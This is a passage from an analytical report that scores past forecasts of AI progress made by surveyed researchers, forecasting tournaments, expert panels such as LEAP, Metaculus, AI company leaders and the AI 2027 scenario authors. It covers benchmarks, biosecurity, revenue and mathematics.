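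In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments and fine-tune a language model (adapt it with extra training) without human help. AI agents could do both by 2026. Respondents expected finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software to be among the last tasks AI would manage within ten years, but AI systems were doing it by 2025. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and it took about three.

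These are a handful of the 39 tasks, and anyone scoring them all would need to define success for each one before checking the results. The organisers kept tasks on the list whether or not they thought AI had already done them, so some of the forecasts were about the past. Still, researchers predicted progress that was too slow in software and mathematics and too fast in laundry. The recent senior panels avoided this kind of mistake because they rarely made forecasts.

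These results don't show whether the highly cited respondents did better on these tasks. The anonymised answers are public, but about 250 people answered each task question, and the surveyors looked up citation counts for only 369 of the 2,778 respondents. That leaves about 33 people per task with a known count, or eight in each citation quartile. To compare senior and junior researchers properly, the surveyors would have to look up the remaining respondents' citation counts and wait for more of the task forecasts to come due. Newer expert panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are asked about dates as near as the end of 2026, so some of their forecasts can be checked sooner.

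## How forecasting tournaments, expert panels and platforms have done

Since 2021, several organisers have asked forecasters about AI developments in the coming year and then scored their answers. Published researchers, superforecasters and forecasting platforms took part, sometimes answering the same questions, but no academy or commissioned panel did.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos and objects in pictures altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark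 as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. In June 2022, about ten months after the contest opened, a Google model reached 50.3%, close to the level they had forecast for June 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. Their forecasts were slightly too low on video and slightly too high on altered pictures.

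Google happened to publish on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked far better, but the original forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, because the best score by then was 69.6%. The low prizes, about $20 per person per question, don't fully explain the errors. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

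Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse. He had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and at least one person had told his team that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. The next year's results changed his mind. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, with the Metaculus crowd and himself about level in first place, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a 2022 tournament, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was 86.4%.

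This ranking rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own work. The tournament entrants had made forecasts only for 2024 and 2030, so he compared their 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's newer one, which assumes that Metaculus was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the two years as evidence that machine learning researchers improved their calibration. But Steinhardt based his view of researchers on hallway conversations in the first year, and on written probabilities from people with a small financial incentive in the second. He more convincingly explains the difference by saying that experts forecast better when they have to write down a number and have something at stake.

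### The 2022 tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, who coined the term "superforecaster", is the institute's chief scientist. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025.

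Four of the answers concerned what AI could do:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The average of 24.6% is better than it looks. A probability for a benchmark score has to mean the chance of scoring at least that high, so a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given it 50%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore nearly on target, and their 21.4% on MATH puts the result at about the 79th percentile of what they expected, which is a common size of error. The superforecasters' figures put the MATH and MMLU results above their 90th percentile, which should be rare for one benchmark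 and rarer still for both.

The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so the low probabilities forecasters gave it were bad forecasts. The experts' Brier penalty was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed a recent result. Early in the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Google's model had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about that result in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

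Across all 38 questions, only some of which were about AI, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations behind the typical participant.

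But individuals in both groups did worse than the "no change" and trend baselines, partly, the institute notes, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains why a good record on such questions can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Even if it happens in year 50, the first forecaster's total Brier penalty is 1.00 and the second's is 0.98. The logarithmic score would clearly separate them as soon as the catastrophe happened, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens.

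Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat a forecast that extended the existing trend.

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to judge whose long-term views to trust. So far they cannot, because the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. More answers are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

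### A year ahead, with 421 volunteers

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 people did. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes them as mostly junior. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and 80% of those had five years or less, so a senior body would probably have appointed few of the forecasters. Half of them thought that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030.

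| Benchmark | Best score shown to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

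These are good forecasts. A forecast of no change would have been far off on all five, and the median was almost exact on two. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model around the time the survey opened, and the organisers later added that figure to the question. Forecasters who saw it had to predict a rise to 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

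The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking. Few of the respondents who explained their answers had extrapolated from earlier scores, and many based their forecasts on the mistaken belief that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

The respondents did less well on questions about risk. OpenAI at the time rated its models' risk level in several categories, and respondents forecast whether each level would rise. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone on. Respondents had not expected models to give beginners meaningful help with dangerous biology.

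The respondents' largest error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One cause was an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

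But they overestimated public concern. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. So they were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI's effects. Epoch AI thinks they probably did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from.

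Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Biology: a test passed early and a trial that disappointed

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One question was when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030.

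According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists knew the biology but misjudged how capable AI already was when they answered.

This mistake mattered because the median specialist in the same survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. By the specialists' own estimates, an official who used the lower figure because that condition seemed years away would have been using the wrong one almost immediately.

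It would be easy to conclude that biologists underestimate AI. A later trial produced the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked three groups to forecast the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

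| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The samples were small, but this order held in more than 75% of the researchers' resampling runs.

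The virologists' main error was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. Their median forecast was 30%, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is. Their median forecast with AI was ten percentage points higher, while the superforecasters' was eight points higher. The virologists expected a smaller proportional gain, since the superforecasters thought AI would double the success rate. Both groups were wrong to expect a gain, because the trial found no significant difference between novices with and without AI.

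A model can therefore match expert virologists on questions about experiments without enabling a beginner to carry one out. Specialists in the same field erred in opposite directions when they forecast this capability and its impact.

### The panel that comes closest to a senior body

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the nearest thing to a commissioned panel whose forecasts are scored. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed it monthly since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult.

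The panel's organizers invited experts from four communities. The computer scientists were highly cited AI researchers, spread across age groups, and people who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists were leading figures in the field and people who had written well-cited work on technology. The industry experts had contributed to frontier models or worked at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy experts were research staff at influential institutions. The organizers also added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and accepted recommendations from those already invited. The first paper covers 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

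Participants spent more time than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey of 2023. The organisers specify in advance how each question will be resolved, and part of participants' pay depends on their accuracy, measured with a proper scoring rule. Industry is poorly represented, with only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list (about 3%) taking part, compared with 11% of the policy list. The organisers weight the answers to correct for such differences, but weighting cannot add the knowledge of company staff who did not take part.

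In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, soon after the survey closed.

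According to a reader's comment under that report, the score rested on 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. The experts had in effect forecast two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck may explain part of the jump. The experts' forecast for 2030 was still far too low, because the question is settled by the best score, which can no longer be below 33%.

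The clearest test so far is on time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's members forecast the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was already above the public's forecast for December and within 25 minutes of the other two.

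The median expert's forecast almost exactly matched the slower of METR's two trends, more than a year after evidence of the faster one had appeared. Assuming the 80% measure grows as fast as the 50% one, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December with a doubling time of seven months, or about 6.4 hours with a doubling time of four. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, so it does not settle the question, but it makes 3.4 hours look very unlikely.

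LEAP's members also said when models would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Starting from the Mythos result, the two trends point to somewhere between October 2026 and February 2027. (A mathematics milestone that LEAP's members had considered likely by 2040 also arrived in 2026.)

Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, and in LEAP's late-2025 wave they still were wherever the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than the experts did. They had also changed their minds more about how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 moved up by 0.39 on average, and experts by 0.20. This is what one would hope to see, since superforecasters earn their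 title partly by revising forecasts as news arrives.

### Is 23% of the votes a 23% chance?

LEAP's most quoted early result was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, but members were not asked for probabilities. They read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and forecast what share of LEAP's panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year.

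A forecast of how a panel will vote can differ greatly from a forecast of events. Suppose one member is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed, and that 23% of colleagues will call progress rapid while most call it moderate. This member answers 23% but sees no chance that "rapid" will win. Another member thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. This member also expects an average share of 23%. The published figure does not distinguish between these two views. At most, it can be read as the chance that a panel member picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid".

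Critics raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a blogger who writes as titotal explained the error in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording in both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*. According to the revised version, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The organisers asked the odd question because they needed a result they could check in order to pay people for accurate answers. They can count votes, but nobody can measure "the general level of AI progress". This is a fair defence of the method, but not of the original headline.

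Another unresolved objection is that the question had no option for people who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario. Even in that scenario, AI in 2030 can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the organisers replied that the wording "best matching" allows for slower progress. That is correct, but an official reading "28% slow" would be unlikely to guess how much progress "slow" includes. Officials should use LEAP's questions with measurable answers and ignore this one.

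### Metaculus on its own AI questions

Forecasting platforms have longer records because anyone can look up their old forecasts. In 2023, Metaculus staff scored all the site's settled AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with answers on a scale. They tested both the community's median forecast and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records.

| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 questions on a scale |
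|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline (50%, or every value equally likely) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The staff refuted a claim that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance, particularly for questions on a scale. They also calculated that a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as the community would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

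However, their baseline was easy to beat. If 30% of the 64 events had happened, for example, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. The result shows that the crowd knew something about AI, but it may have known little more than how often such events happen.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) examined a more demanding set of questions, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, because the crowd's underestimates of progress on benchmarks cancelled out its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that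 do little AI work, so the errors on computing power are weaker evidence about AI forecasting than they seem.

Prieto used a form of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and zero means no better than treating every value as equally likely. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, against 2.17 for all questions on a scale across the site. A Metaculus employee replied that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site and makes them harder. Prieto found no sign that bigger crowds did better, although every question had at least 25 forecasters, and the benefit of adding more may be small beyond that number. (AI systems now enter Metaculus's tournaments too, and *AI forecasting in 2026* places them ahead of the public but behind the best human forecasters.)

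### Which group did best on which questions

| Questions | Closest | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, June 2023 | Metaculus crowd | AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind |
| Three benchmarks for 2024 and Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| All 38 settled questions of the 2022 tournament | Trend extrapolation | Experts and superforecasters about level, the public far behind |
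| Laboratory trial, 2025 | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts, then virologists |
| Time horizon for the end of 2026 | Superforecasters and experts about level, both probably too low | The public |

AI experts beat superforecasters on benchmark questions in 2022, when knowing about the latest model helped a great deal. Superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, where the result depended less on what AI could do than on how often beginners fail. Specialists may forecast better when a question depends on recent technical news, and good general forecasters when it depends on what usually happens to people. This is a guess, because the evidence for general forecasters comes from only one trial, and by 2026 superforecasters had caught up with the experts on benchmark questions.

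Metaculus came first and Hypermind last on the same benchmarks, so being a forecasting platform did not guarantee accuracy. The AI Digest volunteers forecast benchmark results for 2025 very well, but nobody gave the same questions to an expert panel or to superforecasters at the time, so their rank is unknown.

The largest disagreement between experts and superforecasters is unresolved. In a pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people experienced in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would run three times as fast as before for a two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. They still disagreed widely about what would follow. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving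 within a year, the experts gave medians above 18% and the superforecasters below 0.5%. The samples are tiny, and the experts were chosen partly because they already forecast AI, but the gap is wide enough that it should be clear by the end of the decade which group was closer.

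## How the people who build AI systems have done

People who build frontier AI systems mostly don't take part in the forecasting tournaments and panels that produce clean scores, so anyone scoring their forecasts has to work out from interviews and essays what each company leader predicted and by what date. This is worth doing because the builders see new models months before anyone else, which is a reason to expect them to forecast best.

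### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky built some of the earliest AI programs. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion "within ten years", unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

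Nobody had built the machine by any of the four deadlines. The wording comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that collects only failures, so it can't show how often the builders were right. But these were two of the most admired people in the field, and their forecasts were much bolder than those of most of the computer scientists whom Donald Michie polled in 1972.

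Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, was working for Google in 2016 when he told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs did come to match specialists on some kinds of scan, but the ten years have passed and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but his advice was about the whole job, and a health service that had followed it would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train.

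### Dated promises from company leaders

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, but true at Anthropic by November 2026 |
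| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Open |

The most disputed forecast is Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He made it in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the world's, he was plainly wrong, and *2025 in AI predictions* called the claim "false in the relevant sense". The kindest reading is that he meant the code at his own company, Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, put AI's share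 there at 80% in June 2026, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put it at 90% in November. Even on that reading, the forecast took about 20 months to come true.

The share of code written by AI also overstates what AI can do, since a model can type nearly every line while a person decides what to build and checks that it works. His January 2026 forecast, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos, is bolder because it covers engineers' work and not only their code. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*, he predicted that AI would take over most of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, and other chief executives on the panel thought that unrealistic.

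If Musk's "probably" is read as "likely" on the US intelligence scale, his forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.46, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. Models had passed most people on many examinations by his deadline, so one could argue about "smarter". But Musk said *any* single human, and months after the deadline even the best model was still bad at reading analogue clocks.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that in 2025 the first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, counts this as a miss. That seems harsh, because coding agents were earning substantial revenue by that September, though agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users. The scorers of the Canadian intelligence reports would have discarded a sentence with "may" in it, which is the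 better treatment here. The Ledger marks one of its five settled forecasts as correct, but it picks the loudest predictions, so the 20% doesn't show how often practitioners in general are right.

Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI is unusual because the company put it in a formal submission to the White House. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by a sceptical outside researcher, describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date. AI has arguably reached Nobel level in mathematics already, but the forecast covers "most disciplines", which is much harder to achieve, and its window closes within months.

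Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have foreseen the direction that code took. With task length doubling every four months, an error of two years is a factor of 64 in task length.

### A scenario written to be graded

Some former insiders have published forecasts that are much easier to score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes period by period how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The team drew on Daniel Kokotajlo's experience working at OpenAI. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but people who mock the title tend to miss that their median dates were somewhat later.

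In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the AI 2027 team, measured the "pace of progress" relative to their scenario. If progress that takes 12 months in the scenario actually takes 16, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they revised it to about 75%.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion when the scenario had predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the curve the team had meant to publish, but 66% of the pace predicted by the curve they did publish, which contained an error. A strict scorer would use the published curve.

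*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the predictions again in August and gave a range of 70–90%. By then the team had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been much slower than the scenario predicted. Dropping these predictions may account for some of the improvement.

These graders were assessing their own predictions. They also expect superhuman AI soon and campaign for companies to slow down, so a finding that the scenario is roughly on track helps their cause. In their favour, they published every prediction in a spreadsheet and have revised their forecasts in both directions. During 2025 they moved their predicted dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from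 late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than he expected.

An outsider has similarly graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge.

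### Slightly too fast, when nearly everyone else was too slow

The broadest comparison of the groups is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were about the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

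Todd also has a reason to find the executives nearly right. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. But he reports his own errors, and the two formal forecasts he got wrong both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had forecast a rate between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one.

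Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made ten forecasts in January, which several of the writer's respected colleagues said were probably too bullish. By August the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Progress was uneven, though. Models had finished a Pokémon game, but none had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

One weakness of Todd's comparison is that executives mostly made their forecasts in interviews, whereas superforecasters and experts gave numbers for questions with fixed rules. Even on the most generous reading, the 90% claim took 20 months to come true, slightly outside his range. The rule also describes a period when progress sped up, so anyone who leaned towards early dates would have looked good. Simon's forecasts would have missed even with the same threefold allowance, which would have given him until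 1988 for the chess champion and until 2025 for machines able to do any human work.

### What the money distorts and what insiders know

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in a stock market listing that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *阿莫迪* (2026). Buyers at that price are paying for revenue that does not exist yet, and the sooner powerful AI arrives, the more the shares are worth. A reader commenting on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) argued that such incentives make executives' forecasts weak evidence, however clever the executives are.

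Critics distrust AI leaders' warnings as well as their promises. In September 2026 Fortune quoted Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that AI leaders who frighten the public "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang sells those leaders their chips and would lose money if they slowed down. The journalist 龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, sees several groups inside each company: marketers and lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who are sincerely worried about the future. An outsider can't easily tell which group is behind a given forecast.

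Nobody has measured how much of the error comes from forecasters' financial interests. Those interests can't be the whole explanation, because Simon and Minsky had no company to take public in the 1960s, and their forecasts were further off than any in the table.

The case for listening to insiders got stronger in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* released internal data that outsiders had not seen, including that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.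 Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They study AI progress full time, but they had lacked information that Anthropic's staff had.

Insiders have their own bias, however. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as productive. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a figure of two times. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

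Seeing the next model early should help much more with forecasts for the coming year than with forecasts for 2030. One of the best longer-range records is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. An independent grader checked 35 of its predictions in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) and found 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong. The share that were fully correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo's record is relevant to whether a panel that excludes company staff can still forecast well, because he had no inside access when he wrote the forecast.

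### Politics and the economy

Nardo argued in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026) that records like these won't transfer to the questions that now matter most. People who forecast AI well did it largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and believing the result even when it sounded like science fiction. No such line exists for whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or for how voters will react to job losses.

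Nardo's evidence is Kokotajlo's own record. In 2021 he correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened on the scale he feared. *AI 2027* follows the same pattern. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese companies still compete. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

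This is persuasive on politics and culture, though it rests mainly on one forecaster. On the economy the record is mixed, and Nardo lists no economic misses. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, but forecasts of revenue were too low. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on benchmarks, yet it had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

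Amodei's best-known economic forecast, from May 2025, is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Zero Shot Press sees early support for it in the 55,000 American layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. But American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so 55,000 in a year is very few. Firms that are cutting staff anyway may also prefer to give AI as the reason.

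## One subject forecast by every group: AI in mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to allowing a fair comparison between the groups. From late 2024 on, prize-winning mathematicians, AI researchers, an expert panel, volunteers, traders and company staff all gave some view of how soon AI would master it, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether an answer is right. None of the AI100, National Academies or UN panels put a date on a mathematical result, so this section uses winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as a substitute for senior bodies. A committee chose the medallists for past work, much as an academy chooses its members, but they won the medal young and spoke for themselves.

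### The benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians designed for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the fourth consists of research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

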